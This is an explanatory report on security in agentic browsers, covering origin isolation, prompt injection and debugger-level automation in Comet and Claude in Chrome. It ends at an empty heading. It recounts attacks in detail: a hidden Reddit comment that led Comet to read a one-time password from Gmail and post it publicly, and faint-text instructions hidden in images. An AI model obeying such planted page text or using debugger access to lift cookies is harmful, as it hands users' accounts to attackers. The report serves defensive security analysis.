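# Security architecture of agentic browsers: page retrieval, autonomous control and debugger-level automation

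## What does a browser protect, and what changes when an AI agent uses it?

An agentic browser is a web browser in which an AI model, either built in or added by an extension, can read pages and take actions for the user. The user asks for something in ordinary language, such as booking a Friday flight, and the model opens pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms to do it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are whole browsers with an agent built in. Google added an agent to Chrome, Microsoft put its Copilot into Edge, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension. Many of these agents work in the browser the user already has open, logged in to the user's mail and bank accounts. Browser makers designed their protections for a situation in which the only parties inside the browser were web pages and a person.

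### A bank page and a hostile page

A user may have their bank open in one tab and an attacker's page in another, and the browser has to run code from both. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) explains the two mechanisms that make this safe. A sandbox keeps page code away from the user's computer, and the same-origin policy keeps the pages away from each other.

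Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, runs page code in separate processes called renderers. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, a renderer doesn't need direct access to the disk, the network or attached devices, so the browser can block that access. An attacker who uses a bug to take over a renderer still has trouble reaching the user's files.

That does little to protect the bank's data, which is already inside the browser. To protect it, the browser has to know which data belongs to whom, and it decides this by origin: the scheme, host name and port of a web address. All three must match exactly. In an example from *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two pages in the same folder of one host share an origin, but changing http to https, dropping the "www" or using a different port number produces a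 new one. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, the part of the HTML standard that defines origins, calls them "the fundamental currency of the web's security model". Pages that share an origin have the same authority, while pages from different origins are treated as potentially hostile to each other.

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops scripts from one origin reading the data of another. When a script in the hostile tab asks for the contents of the bank's page, the browser refuses because the two origins differ. The rule also covers iframes, which show one page inside another. If the bank permits framing, the attacker can show the user the bank's page inside a hostile one, but the attacker's script cannot read it. The details vary between browser features, but the purpose, according to *Same Origin Policy* from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, is to let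 people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering in their sessions with honest ones.

The code that enforces the policy has bugs, so Chrome uses site isolation as a second line of defence. It runs pages from different sites in separate sandboxed processes and keeps most of other sites' data out of each process. The designers assume that a determined attacker will eventually take over one of these processes, called renderers. Chromium's *Site Isolation* justifies this assumption by citing between 5 and 15 potentially exploitable renderer bugs in each of five successive Chrome releases. A "site" is broader than an origin because it ignores subdomains and ports, so two origins under one registered domain may still share a process.

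When a user logs in to a bank's website, the bank's server gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser attaches to later requests to that server. The server accepts the cookie as proof that a request comes from its customer. This is an example of ambient authority, the power a program has merely by running in the user's session. The cookie identifies the browser that sent a request but doesn't show who initiated it. Attackers exploited this long before AI agents existed. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to the bank with the cookie attached. Web developers spent years building defences against this attack.

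Extensions are partly exempt from these protections. An extension is a program that the user adds to the browser, and with the right permissions it can read and change pages on every site. The browser's separation between the bank's page and the hostile page does not restrict an extension that has access to both.

The same-origin policy also does not restrict the user. Wang and colleagues distinguish automated data flows, such as those a script starts, which the policy restricts, from transfers a person makes. A person can copy an account number from the bank's tab and paste it into another without breaking any rule, because the browser treats the copying as the user's decision. An agent fits neither category well, because its transfers are automated but use the route that browsers left open for people.

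### The agent loop

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. To make it operate a browser, developers put it in a loop. The surrounding software sends the model the user's request and an observation of the current page, which may be the page's text, a list of its elements or a screenshot. The model responds by choosing a tool, such as one that clicks a button, types text or opens an address. The browser carries out the action, and the cycle repeats with a new observation until the model reports that the task is done. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of the security of such agents, treats this cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting as common to all of them.

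Each round also adds to a record that Wang and colleagues call the interaction history, which contains the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses so far. An agent needs this history to compare two fares, for example, but it also means that text from the bank's page can still be in the model's input after the agent has moved on to the hostile page. The browser keeps data from separate origins in separate processes, while the history combines that data without any check on origin.

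The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the page's content as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Developers can put markers around the page text and train the model to give it less weight, which helps, but the text is still in the same sequence as the instructions. The model may therefore follow a sentence on a web page that reads like an order. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone plants text or images in content that the agent reads, and the model treats them as instructions. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the user's computer.

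The damage depends on what else the agent can reach. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, divides the setting into four zones of trust: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, the sites the user visits, and the wider internet. Every tool the agent has is a path between zones. A planted instruction alone can make the agent tell the user something false. If the agent can also send requests out, the attacker can collect what is in the conversation, and if it can read logged-in pages too, the attacker can collect those. The firm attacked several products, which automatically attached the user's cookies to the agent's requests and so brought back cross-site request forgery in a new form. It did not name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so outsiders cannot check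 which products had which flaw.

Those combinations suggest sorting agents by what they do. Passive retrieval means giving the model a page's content without clicking, typing or submitting anything. Autonomous control is a loop in which the model chooses and carries out clicks, keystrokes, scrolling and navigation without a person making each one. The evidence that follows bears on whether this distinction is a real security boundary or only describes what the user intended, and so on whether precautions can be limited to autonomous control.

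### A request for a summary

On August 20, 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, two members of the security and privacy staff at the browser company Brave, published one of the clearest early attacks on an agentic browser. In *Agentic Browser Security*, they showed a user opening a Reddit post in Perplexity's Comet and clicking the button to summarize the page. One comment under the post contained instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. The user had asked only for a summary, but the agent followed the comment's instructions because Comet passed part of the page straight to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request.

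The user did nothing after clicking the summary button. The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address. It then used that email address to start a new login through a variant of the URL that bypassed the existing login, which caused Perplexity to email a one-time password. The agent read the password in Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and password, so the attacker could take over the Perplexity account.

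Chaikin and Sahib described the same-origin policy as "effectively useless" against this attack, along with cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), the mechanism by which a server permits scripts from other origins to read its data. The comment contained no script, so there was no cross-origin request for the browser to refuse. The agent opened Gmail the way a person would, and Gmail's server received a valid cookie. The agent then posted the reply on Reddit, as the user could have done. Each action was legitimate on its own, but the password passed from one origin to the other inside the model's context, where the browser enforces no restrictions. Site isolation would have made no difference even if it had worked perfectly, because the agent had permission to read each page from its own process.

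The attacker also didn't need a website, since a comment on someone else's was enough. Summarizing a page requires only passive retrieval, but Comet gave the model writing the summary access to autonomous control tools, even when the user clicked the summary button.

Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity issued a first fix two days later, but a retest on July 28 showed that the fix was incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed by August 13, and Brave published its findings the following week. Brave later added a note saying that further testing had found the attack still not fully mitigated. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying "this vulnerability is fixed", which is hard to reconcile with Brave's note.

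Brave competes with Perplexity and was developing its own agent at the time, and a demonstration on one product doesn't show how often the attack would succeed. But the weakness also appeared beyond Comet's summary button. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that they had passed instructions to Comet through faint text in an image, which a user would hardly notice. They also found that Fellou, another AI browser, sent a page's content to its model when the user had only asked it to open the page. Researchers who don't sell browsers have since confirmed the general problem, including Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who moved data between origins through ChatGPT Atlas.

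### Can the model keep instructions and page text apart?

Chaikin and Sahib proposed four remedies. The browser should separate the user's instructions from the page's content before sending them to the model, and the model's proposed actions should be checked against the user's request. Sensitive actions, such as sending an email, should require the user's confirmation, and agentic browsing should be isolated from ordinary browsing.

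Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, argues that a model receives trusted instructions and untrusted content in the same stream of tokens, and that nobody has demonstrated a convincing way for it to tell them apart, despite many attempts. He expects that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension is "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely".

The first of these two claims is much better supported. It requires only that the model fail to separate the user's request from the page's content, which the repeated attacks on Comet illustrate. The second also requires that nothing outside the model can contain an agent once a page has fooled it. Yet Willison himself pointed to CaMeL, which enforces its rules in software around the model, as a credible approach. He and Brave also disagree less than his tone suggests. Chaikin and Sahib had written that once a model has received both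 the user's request and the page, its output is potentially unsafe, and three of their four remedies apply after that point. When Brave later released its own agent for testing, it gave the agent a separate browser profile without the user's logins and still warned that agentic browsing is "inherently dangerous".

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a position close to Willison's first claim. It compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'", as an NCSC specialist put it in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not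 SQL injection* therefore suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its powers on that party's behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but the article argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what a confused model can do and should not use one where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

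Browser engineers had discussed a similar conclusion a few weeks earlier, in a November 2025 discussion minuted in W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025). One participant found it encouraging that model-level defences would probably never be robust enough, because this pointed towards deterministic controls, meaning rules that ordinary software applies the same way every time. Such a control might fix the set of sites on which an agent can act for a given request. The participant compared this approach to site isolation, which also assumes that an attacker will get in and focuses on limiting what the attacker can then reach. Another participant argued that any boundary wide enough to let the agent shop would also let a shop persuade it to buy a slightly more expensive product. The first replied that this was a different and less frightening problem than a shop that could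 read the customer's email. That seems right, though a boundary of this kind only limits the harm and doesn't ensure that the agent acts in the user's interest.

Without such controls, the bank site in the first tab is much less protected than it used to be. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that where an agent can read and act across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

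### Three ways to build the agent

How far an agent can reach across origins depends partly on where its developers put it. There are three common builds.

The browser's maker can build the agent into the browser, as in Atlas, Comet and Gemini in Chrome. The maker then decides what page content the model receives and which actions the browser accepts from it, and can write restrictions into the browser's code. The maker can also give the agent the browser's broad access to content across origins, which is useful for answering a question about several tabs but dangerous for the reasons above.

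An agent in an extension, such as Claude for Chrome, works within the permissions that the browser offers to extensions, which can be broad. *Mind the Web* reports that such an agent can directly reach resources including the user's tabs, live sessions and page structure, and in some configurations local files. The extension's developers do not control the browser, so they have to work with the limits that the browser maker provides.

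The third build is a separate program that drives a browser from outside. It often starts a fresh browser on the user's machine, without the user's cookies or saved passwords, or runs one on a remote computer. An attacker then has little ambient authority to exploit until the agent logs in somewhere, which many useful tasks require. One engineer at the W3C discussion reported that some of these tools ask users to put their master password in a configuration file for the agent, which removes most of the protection a clean browser provides.

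Programs of this third kind commonly send their commands through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), which debugging and automation tools use to inspect and control Chromium browsers. According to Chromium's *Chrome DevTools Protocol Contribution Guidelines*, CDP began as a channel for Chrome's own developer tools but now mostly serves outside software.

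## How does an agentic browser fetch a page, and how does it take control of one?

An agent inside the browser can also use CDP. Chrome's debugger permission lets extensions attach to tabs and send them CDP commands. Comet and Claude in Chrome (formerly Claude for Chrome) both rely on this permission. Comet is a whole browser, but the code that operates its pages is in extensions that Perplexity ships with it.

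Much of what outsiders know about Comet comes from reverse engineering. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found that Perplexity had documented no sandboxing or containment for Comet beyond its work against prompt injection. But the security firm Zenity examined the code of Comet's extensions and found checks that stop the agent from opening certain addresses. What follows relies mainly on Zenity Labs' account, *Perplexity Comet*. It is undated and gives no version number, and Perplexity updates the extensions from its own servers, so details may have changed.

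### One request through Comet

In Zenity's example, a user asks Comet to open the news site Hacker News and click the top link. The user types this into a side panel called the Sidecar, which is a web page from perplexity.ai that Comet displays next to the user's tab. The Sidecar sends the request to Perplexity's servers, where the model runs. The servers reply with a stream of server-sent events, over a connection that stays open so that they can keep sending messages. This stream carries the model's answer, a few words at a time, and commands for the browser.

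Most of these commands are simple. BROWSER_OPEN_TAB opens an address in a new tab, and others close or group tabs. GET_URL_CONTENT fetches a page and parses its content, so it is the closest of these commands to passive retrieval. Zenity Labs did not specify whether GET_URL_CONTENT sends the user's cookies. If it does, a request for a bank's address could return the user's account page rather than the public one.

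ENTROPY_REQUEST is different because it starts a series of actions. The message contains the task and the address of a second connection. The Sidecar passes it to an extension called comet-agent, which opens a WebSocket, a connection that carries messages in both directions, directly to Perplexity's servers. Under autonomous control, the servers send one instruction after another over the WebSocket, and the extension carries out each one and sends back the result. For the Hacker News request, the instructions might be to navigate to the site, read the page and click the first link. When the task is finished, the result returns over the WebSocket, and the model uses it to complete the answer in the conversation stream.

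The comet-agent extension contains all the code for these steps. A second extension manages tabs and side panels, and gives Perplexity's web app access to the user's browsing history, most visited sites and tab content so that the app can make suggestions. The web app can therefore read page content without using the automation connection. The third extension only stores files for the interface and declares no permissions.

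According to Zenity Labs, the two channels exist for practical reasons. The conversation needs a steady flow of text to the user, while automation needs fast traffic both ways, including screenshots. The command to open a tab travels over the conversation stream and the command to read a page's elements travels over the WebSocket, so the channels do not separate reading from acting. The division also does not prevent a misled model from taking control of the browser, because a message in the conversation stream opens the WebSocket. A model that followed instructions planted in a page fetched with GET_URL_CONTENT could issue an ENTROPY_REQUEST next. Brave's Reddit demonstration followed the same pattern.

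### The same request through Claude in Chrome

*Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)*, published on March 1, 2026, is based on the programmer sshh12's reading of the extension's source code. In that version, the loop ran inside the extension, which called Anthropic's servers for each of the model's decisions.

If the user had typed the Hacker News request into Claude's side panel, the extension would first have put together a prompt that included instructions downloaded from Anthropic, the addresses and titles of the tabs in the session, and sometimes advice about the site. It would then have sent the prompt to the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a list of available tools. The model could use all of them on an ordinary web page, but on Chrome's internal pages it could only navigate elsewhere. The model would have replied with a tool call, such as "navigate" with the address of Hacker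 News.

Before running each tool call, the extension checked whether the user had allowed that type of action on that site. If the user had not yet decided, the side panel showed a prompt and the loop waited. If the user refused, the model received an error instead of the tool's result. Once Hacker News was open, the model could call read_page, which returned the page's elements with a reference number for each, and then request a click on the top link by its number. The loop ended when the model replied without calling a tool, and the extension then detached the debugger from all tabs.

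A page can send the tab to another site after the model has chosen what to click but before the click happens. To guard against this, the extension compared the tab's current domain with the original one before it clicked, typed or filled in a form.

One of the reading tools, "find", called a second instance of Claude. When the main model used it to look for something like a login button, the extension sent the page's full list of elements to the second instance, which picked out up to 20 matches and gave a reason for each. The main model therefore doesn't have to read a long list, but text planted in the page also reaches a second model, whose answer then goes to the main one as a tool result.

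The extension also had a quick mode, which skipped formal tool calls to save time. The model wrote one-letter commands, such as C with a pair of coordinates to click, T to type, N to open an address and J to run JavaScript. The extension ran each batch of commands, sent the model a new screenshot and waited for the next batch. sshh12 wrote that every tool execution passed through the permission manager, but described the step-by-step check only for the standard loop, so it is less clear how the check applied to a batch of quick commands.

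A model outside the side panel could also direct the browser. The extension could take tool requests from Claude Desktop or from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, through native messaging, Chrome's mechanism for connecting an extension to a program on the user's computer. Each request named a tool and its arguments, and the extension ran the tool in the user's browser and returned the result. According to Trail of Bits' *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting*, each program connects through its own helper program, which it registers with Chrome, and the two can conflict. The tabs these programs used were grouped separately from the side panel's tabs but were still in the user's own browser. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code confirms that it shares the browser's login state and can reach any site where the user is already signed in.

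### What has changed since version 1.0.56

The extension had reached version 1.0.105 by November 4, 2026, according to Extension Auditor's *Claude Chrome extension security report*. The largest documented change came in August, when Anthropic turned the side panel into a session of Claude Cowork, its agent for longer tasks. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that sessions now belong to the user's account, so someone can start a task in a browser tab and finish it on a phone.

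These sessions run in the cloud, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, so commands presumably now reach the extension from outside the browser, as they do in Comet. Extension Auditor noted a WebSocket bridge in version 1.0.93 that could carry these commands, although its report does not connect the bridge with Cowork. Users can switch back to the classic side panel, which is still the default for some business customers. The March reading probably describes that panel better than the new one.

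The permission check has also changed. In March, the extension asked the user by default before acting on a new site. The new side panel starts in "Automatically approve" mode, in which Claude keeps working while a separate check compares consequential actions, such as sending a message, with the user's original request. Users can still choose to be asked before each action by selecting "Manually approve", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. When Claude Code's own automatic mode has approved a call to a site, the extension generally skips its per-site check for that call. The list of tools has also grown. Anthropic's documentation mentions browser_batch, which combines several browser actions in one call and is not among the 21 tools that sshh12 listed.

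### What the model sees

Both products give the model several views of a page, and each view leaves something out.

Extracted text is the simplest way to present a page to the model. Comet's GetPageText converts the page to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. Claude's get_page_text finds the part of the page most likely to hold an article and returns its text with the page's title and address. This works well for summaries, but the text may leave out details such as a price in a box beside the article, and it gives the model little information about where the buttons are.

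An accessibility tree is a structured list of a page's elements with their roles and names. Browsers build one so that screen readers can describe pages to blind users. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on old versions of websites, gives an example from an early Wikipedia page. A link written in HTML, the page's source code, as a tag with several attributes becomes a short tree entry for a clickable, visible link named "Home". In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single field for entering a weight took over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree.

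Comet gets the tree that Chrome has already built. Claude's extension instead puts a script into the page that gives each element a role and a name and produces a similar list, by default up to 15 levels deep and 50,000 characters long. Both give the elements reference numbers, so the model can choose a button to click by its number without working out where it is on the screen.

An agent that relies on the tree can miss elements that the page labels poorly. In September 2025, an engineer at the software company Harness asked Comet to click a picture of a shopping cart on a small test page. Harness' *Reverse Engineering Comet* (2025) reports that Comet could not find the picture, even with a text description added, until the engineer put it inside a proper button element. Comet's model also told the engineer that it did not use screenshots, but a model's answers about its own software are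 weak evidence. Zenity Labs found screenshots in Comet's WebSocket traffic and a tool that clicks at pixel coordinates, so either the model's answer was wrong or Harness and Zenity examined different versions. Harness sells a testing tool that uses screenshots, so it had a reason to show the problems of working without them.

A screenshot shows the part of the page currently on screen, roughly as the user sees it, including pictures, unlabelled icons and windows that cover other elements. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can choose a button further down, while an agent that reads the page's structure may detect it from the start. The structure may also contain text that the user cannot see. Claude's read_page returned non-visible elements by default in version 1.0.56, which helps the model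 find a menu that hasn't opened yet but also gives an attacker a place to hide instructions from the user.

Screenshots do not remove this problem. Brave's test showed that a model can read text in an image that is too faint for the user to see. An agent that also reads the page's structure is exposed to text hidden there as well.

There isn't much evidence on whether the choice of view changes how often attacks work. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a small comparison on a test calendar site, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 attempts when the model had only the accessibility tree and in 11 of 105 when it also had screenshots. With so few successes, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The paper's main experiments used only the tree, partly because it guarantees that planted text reaches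 the model exactly as written, so they can't show how well a model resists instructions in an image.

The effect of the view is clearer for ordinary tasks. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 330 workplace tasks, such as filtering lists and ordering items, and varied what the models saw. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, set to think at length, completed 55.8% of the tasks with the tree, which took an average of 6,720 tokens per step. With the page's HTML and added layout information, it completed 73.3% but used 56,653 tokens per step. Adding screenshots to the tree gave 59.7% and used only about 700 more tokens per step than the tree alone. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, completed 46.4% of the tasks with the tree but only 27.6% with the HTML.

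Enomoto and colleagues found that the weaker model more often tried to use elements that did not exist, apparently because it lost track in the longer input. The stronger models made fewer clicks that another element blocked, probably because the HTML, unlike the tree, included which elements lay on top of others. Today's leading models are considerably stronger than GPT-5.1, so developers may have good reason to show them more of each page despite the cost, which would also expose the models to more content that the user never sees.

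### Separate tools, shared privileges

The table lists the main tools in Zenity's account of Comet and in version 1.0.56 of Claude in Chrome. "Scripting" means the extension injects a script into the page through Chrome's ordinary extension interface, and "debugger" means it uses CDP. "Unknown" means the method isn't clear from either account.

| Product | Tool | What it does | Reads or acts | Method |
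|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | GET_URL_CONTENT | Fetches and parses a page | Reads | Unknown |
| Comet | BROWSER_OPEN_TAB | Opens an address in a new tab | Acts | Unknown |
| Comet | ENTROPY_REQUEST | Starts multi-step control | Both | Opens a WebSocket for the tools below |
| Comet | ReadPage | Returns the accessibility tree | Reads | Debugger |
| Comet | GetPageText | Converts the page to Markdown | Reads | Unknown |
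| Comet | ComputerBatch | Clicks, drags, scrolls and presses keys | Acts | Debugger |
| Comet | FormInput | Sets the value of a form field | Acts | Unknown |
| Comet | Navigate | Opens an address or goes back or forward | Acts | Unknown |
| Claude | read_page | Returns a list of elements like an accessibility tree | Reads | Scripting |
| Claude | find | Has a second model call search that list | Reads | Scripting |
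| Claude | get_page_text | Extracts the main text | Reads | Unknown |
| Claude | computer (screenshot, zoom) | Captures an image of the page | Reads | Debugger |
| Claude | computer (click, type, drag) | Operates the mouse and keyboard | Acts | Debugger |
| Claude | form_input | Sets the value of a form field | Acts | Script in the page, probably scripting |
| Claude | navigate | Opens an address or goes back or forward | Acts | Chrome's ordinary tab controls |
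| Claude | javascript_tool | Runs code that the model writes | Both | Unknown |
| Claude | read_network_requests | Lists the addresses a tab has contacted | Reads | Unknown |
| Claude | read_console_messages | Returns the page's debugging messages | Reads | Unknown |

Comet uses separate tools to read the accessibility tree (ReadPage) and to click buttons (ComputerBatch), but both need Chrome's debugger permission. If Perplexity removed ComputerBatch to make a read-only agent, the extension would still need that permission for ReadPage. Chrome would therefore still let the extension send clicks, and only the extension's own code would prevent it from doing so.

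Claude can read a page's elements without the debugger but needs it for screenshots. CHEQ's *The Cyborg Session*, an analysis of how websites can detect the extension, independently supports this part of sshh12's account. It found a script for building an accessibility tree among the extension's files. CHEQ also attributes the tools for reading network requests and console messages and for running JavaScript to the debugger. This is plausible, but CHEQ based it on the extension's documentation and requested permissions, which show what the extension can do but not how each tool works.

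The reading tools can return data more sensitive than the page itself. The read_network_requests tool omits the headers and contents of requests, but Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* warns that the tool's output can still expose session identifiers and login tokens. Anyone who obtains a valid login token may be able to act as the user without controlling the browser.

When a user installs the extension, Anthropic explains that the scripting permission lets Claude read text and the debugger permission lets it click, type and take screenshots. Without the debugger permission, the extension would lose screenshots and its most direct means of control, but it could still act on pages. A script that can read a page can usually change it too, and the form_input tool fills in fields from inside the page. The navigate tool needs neither permission to send the tab to a new address. In version 1.0.56,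 Anthropic therefore drew the line between reading and acting in the extension's permission manager, which counted a screenshot as reading and a click as acting, although the extension used the same debugger access for both.

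## What can an agent do with debugger access that it could not do without it?

Version 1.0.56 of Claude in Chrome could list a page's buttons with an ordinary script, but it used the debugger to click them. Web pages can distinguish a script's clicks from a user's, but clicks made through the debugger protocol (CDP) look like the user's.

CDP consists of messages between the browser and another program. As Chrome for Developers' *Chrome DevTools Protocol* explains, each message is a command or an event, written in JSON, a text format for structured data. A command tells the browser to do something, such as take a screenshot, and the browser returns a result or an error. An event notifies the program that something has happened, such as the page requesting an image. The browser sends events only after the program turns them on.

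Related commands and events form a domain. The Network domain deals with traffic, the DOM domain with the page's elements, and the Input domain with the mouse and keyboard. A command's full name begins with its domain, as in Page.captureScreenshot.

The program also has to specify what it wants to inspect, which Chromium's guidelines call a target. A target may be a page, a frame embedded in a page or a worker (a background script). A session is one program's connection to one target. A special browser target accepts commands that affect the whole browser.

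Site isolation means one tab can hold several targets. If a shop embeds a payment form from another site, Chrome normally runs the form in its own process and gives it its own target. Since Chrome 125, an extension attached to the shop's page can add such frames to its session, according to Chrome for Developers' *chrome.debugger*. Chrome adds them automatically only one level at a time.

Programs outside the browser usually reach CDP through a port that Chrome opens when started with a particular option. Extensions cannot set that option, so they use chrome.debugger instead, which carries the same kind of messages and requires the debugger permission.

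### One click and one scroll

sshh12's account of Claude in Chrome gives the steps of a click. Suppose the model asks to click a search button. The extension attaches to the tab and hides the overlay that Claude draws on the page. It then sends the command Input.dispatchMouseEvent three times, each time with a different type. The type mouseMoved puts the pointer on the search button. After a delay of 100 milliseconds, mousePressed pushes the mouse button down and mouseReleased lets it go. The extension then restores the overlay. For a double click it repeats the press and release with a higher click count, and for a drag it moves the pointer between the press and the release.

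Each of these commands needs coordinates. The model picks them from a screenshot, which may not be the same size as the page. Chromium's Input domain measures positions in CSS pixels, the units of web layout, from the edges of the visible page. A high-resolution screen may use four physical pixels to draw one CSS pixel, so the raw screenshot can be much larger than the layout. The extension scales the screenshot down, partly to save tokens, and stores the scale to convert the model's coordinates back. If the visible page is 1,500 CSS pixels wide and the model's picture of it is 1,200 wide, a click the model requests at (600, 400) lands at (750, 500) on the page.

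An agent with debugger access can click at any coordinates visible in the tab, including those inside embedded frames. If a shop's page embeds a payment form from another origin, the agent can click a button in that form with one command, although the same-origin policy blocks the shop page's scripts from accessing it.

Scrolling also uses Input.dispatchMouseEvent, with the type mouseWheel. The model chooses a direction and 1 to 10 wheel ticks, and the extension converts each tick to 100 pixels. The default is three ticks, or 300 pixels. The extension then takes a new screenshot automatically. Chromium's *Support Wheel input source in Action API* uses the same command to add wheel scrolling to ChromeDriver, a tool for testing websites, so the method is not unique to agents.

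Claude's permission manager classified scrolling as reading, although the extension scrolled with the same command it used to click. The classification makes sense from the user's point of view, since reading a long page requires scrolling.

### Why agents want trusted input

When someone clicks a button, the browser creates an event and passes it to the page's code. These page events are separate from the notifications that CDP sends. Each page event has a read-only field named isTrusted. According to JetBrains' *isTrusted*, a programmers' reference, the field is true if the browser generated the event and false if a script dispatched it or called an element's click function.

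To tell whether a click is genuine, a page can also check for the mouse-down and mouse-up events that always precede a real one. The documentation for Puppeteer, an automation library that the Chrome Browser Automation team maintains, describes this clue. Puppeteer drives Chrome through CDP by default, and all the input it generates is trusted and comes with the proper accompanying events. An agent that sends mousePressed and mouseReleased through CDP gets the same result.

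An agent that clicks with ordinary scripts will fail on any site that ignores untrusted events. It isn't clear how many sites do. Anthropic evidently expected many to accept them, because Claude's form_input tool sets a field's value from a script and then fires its own events to signal the change. But an agent has to work on sites its developers have never seen, and with trusted input they don't need to find out which sites ignore untrusted events.

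Input from an agent that uses CDP has the same isTrusted value as input from a person, so a site cannot use isTrusted to tell whether a visitor is human.

Without debugger access, an extension can use a content script, which runs alongside the page's own code. The script can read and change pages on sites where the user has given the extension access. It can scroll an ordinary page, follow a link and fill in most forms. But its input is untrusted, and some Chrome features ignore untrusted input. Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* says the debugger permission may let an extension drive interactions that a site's own JavaScript cannot, because they normally require the user to operate Chrome.

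A browser maker can instead write control code into the browser, with commands as narrow as it likes. natorion's *When your user is an AI agent*, a personal post by a developer of Chrome's tools for AI agents, gives the example of Chrome's own agent, whose model has no direct access to stored passwords. When the model needs to sign in, Chrome's password manager does so after the user confirms. A browser maker could likewise provide a command that only scrolls. Developers of ordinary extensions can't do this and have to use what CDP offers.

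An agent most clearly needs CDP to click, type and drag on sites that accept only trusted input. Scrolling needs it mainly where a page responds to the wheel itself, such as a map that zooms. Agents also use CDP for tasks that don't need it, such as reading text, listing a page's elements and opening an address. Extensions can capture what is on screen through other Chrome interfaces.

An agent probably also needs debugger access to upload a file. Claude's file_upload tool takes the path of a file on the user's computer, and a script in a page cannot open a file from its path. According to the tool's description, the model should not click a site's upload button, because that opens an operating system window that the model can't see.

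### What else the permission opens

An extension that needs only trusted clicks must request the whole debugger permission. Chrome for Developers lists 27 Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) domains available under that permission. The documentation for bdg, a command-line tool for CDP, lists 53 in total, so extensions get about half.

That half includes the Runtime domain, which lets an extension run any JavaScript in a page. The DOM and CSS domains let it change the page's content and appearance, and Network and Fetch let it read and alter traffic. *Chrowned by an Extension* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2023) points out that a malicious extension could change the recipient of a transfer on a banking page and hide the change from the user.

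Cookies are the most sensitive data that debugger access exposes when an agent works in logged-in sessions. Sites often mark login cookies so that scripts in their pages cannot read them, but natorion notes that CDP returns those cookies too. Moreno and colleagues found that an extension attached to any ordinary tab could retrieve every cookie in the browser. An agent attached only to a news site could therefore have collected the cookie for the user's bank.

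Other Chrome interfaces also offer some of these powers. Moreno and colleagues list separate extension permissions for running scripts, managing cookies, intercepting traffic and taking screenshots. An extension with the debugger permission can do all of this without requesting the others. In June 2022 they counted at least 434 extensions in the Chrome Web Store that used it. An extension may need the permission for something quite small. BrowserStack, which makes tools for testing websites, says its extension requests it to slow down the network connection.

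### What Chrome withholds

Chromium's guidelines treat most programs that use CDP as trusted but add checks for extensions, to stop them from reaching the file system or escaping the sandbox. According to the security FAQ, an extension with the debugger permission should not be able to operate Chrome's settings, install other extensions, run a downloaded program or run its own code outside the sandbox.

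Chrome's developers added these limits gradually. In March 2018, *Do not allow chrome.debugger to attach to web ui pages* (Gozman, 2018) barred extensions from debugging Chrome's internal pages, such as its settings. If a tab moves to one of those pages, Chrome detaches the extension. Three months later, *Restrict debugging file:-scheme URLs* (Cronin, 2018) barred extensions from debugging files on the user's computer unless the user has allowed the extension to read files.

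The list of domains available to extensions has also changed. Moreno and colleagues wrote that extensions could not use the Target domain, but Chrome now allows this so that extensions can work with embedded frames. They also described a command in the Browser domain that could give a site microphone access without asking the user, but that domain is not on Chrome's current list.

Chrome warns users at two points. Before installation, it tells them that the extension can access the "page debugger backend", wording that Moreno and colleagues considered too vague to convey the risk. When an extension attaches to a tab, Chrome displays a banner in every open tab until the extension detaches. Cancelling the banner detaches the extension, but Moreno and colleagues found that it could immediately attach again, so the cancel button seemed to do nothing.

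Some users never see the banner. A startup option turns it off, and pfeldman's Chromium change *DevTools* disabled it for extensions that an organisation's administrator force-installs on its computers.

### Three reports of extensions exceeding these limits

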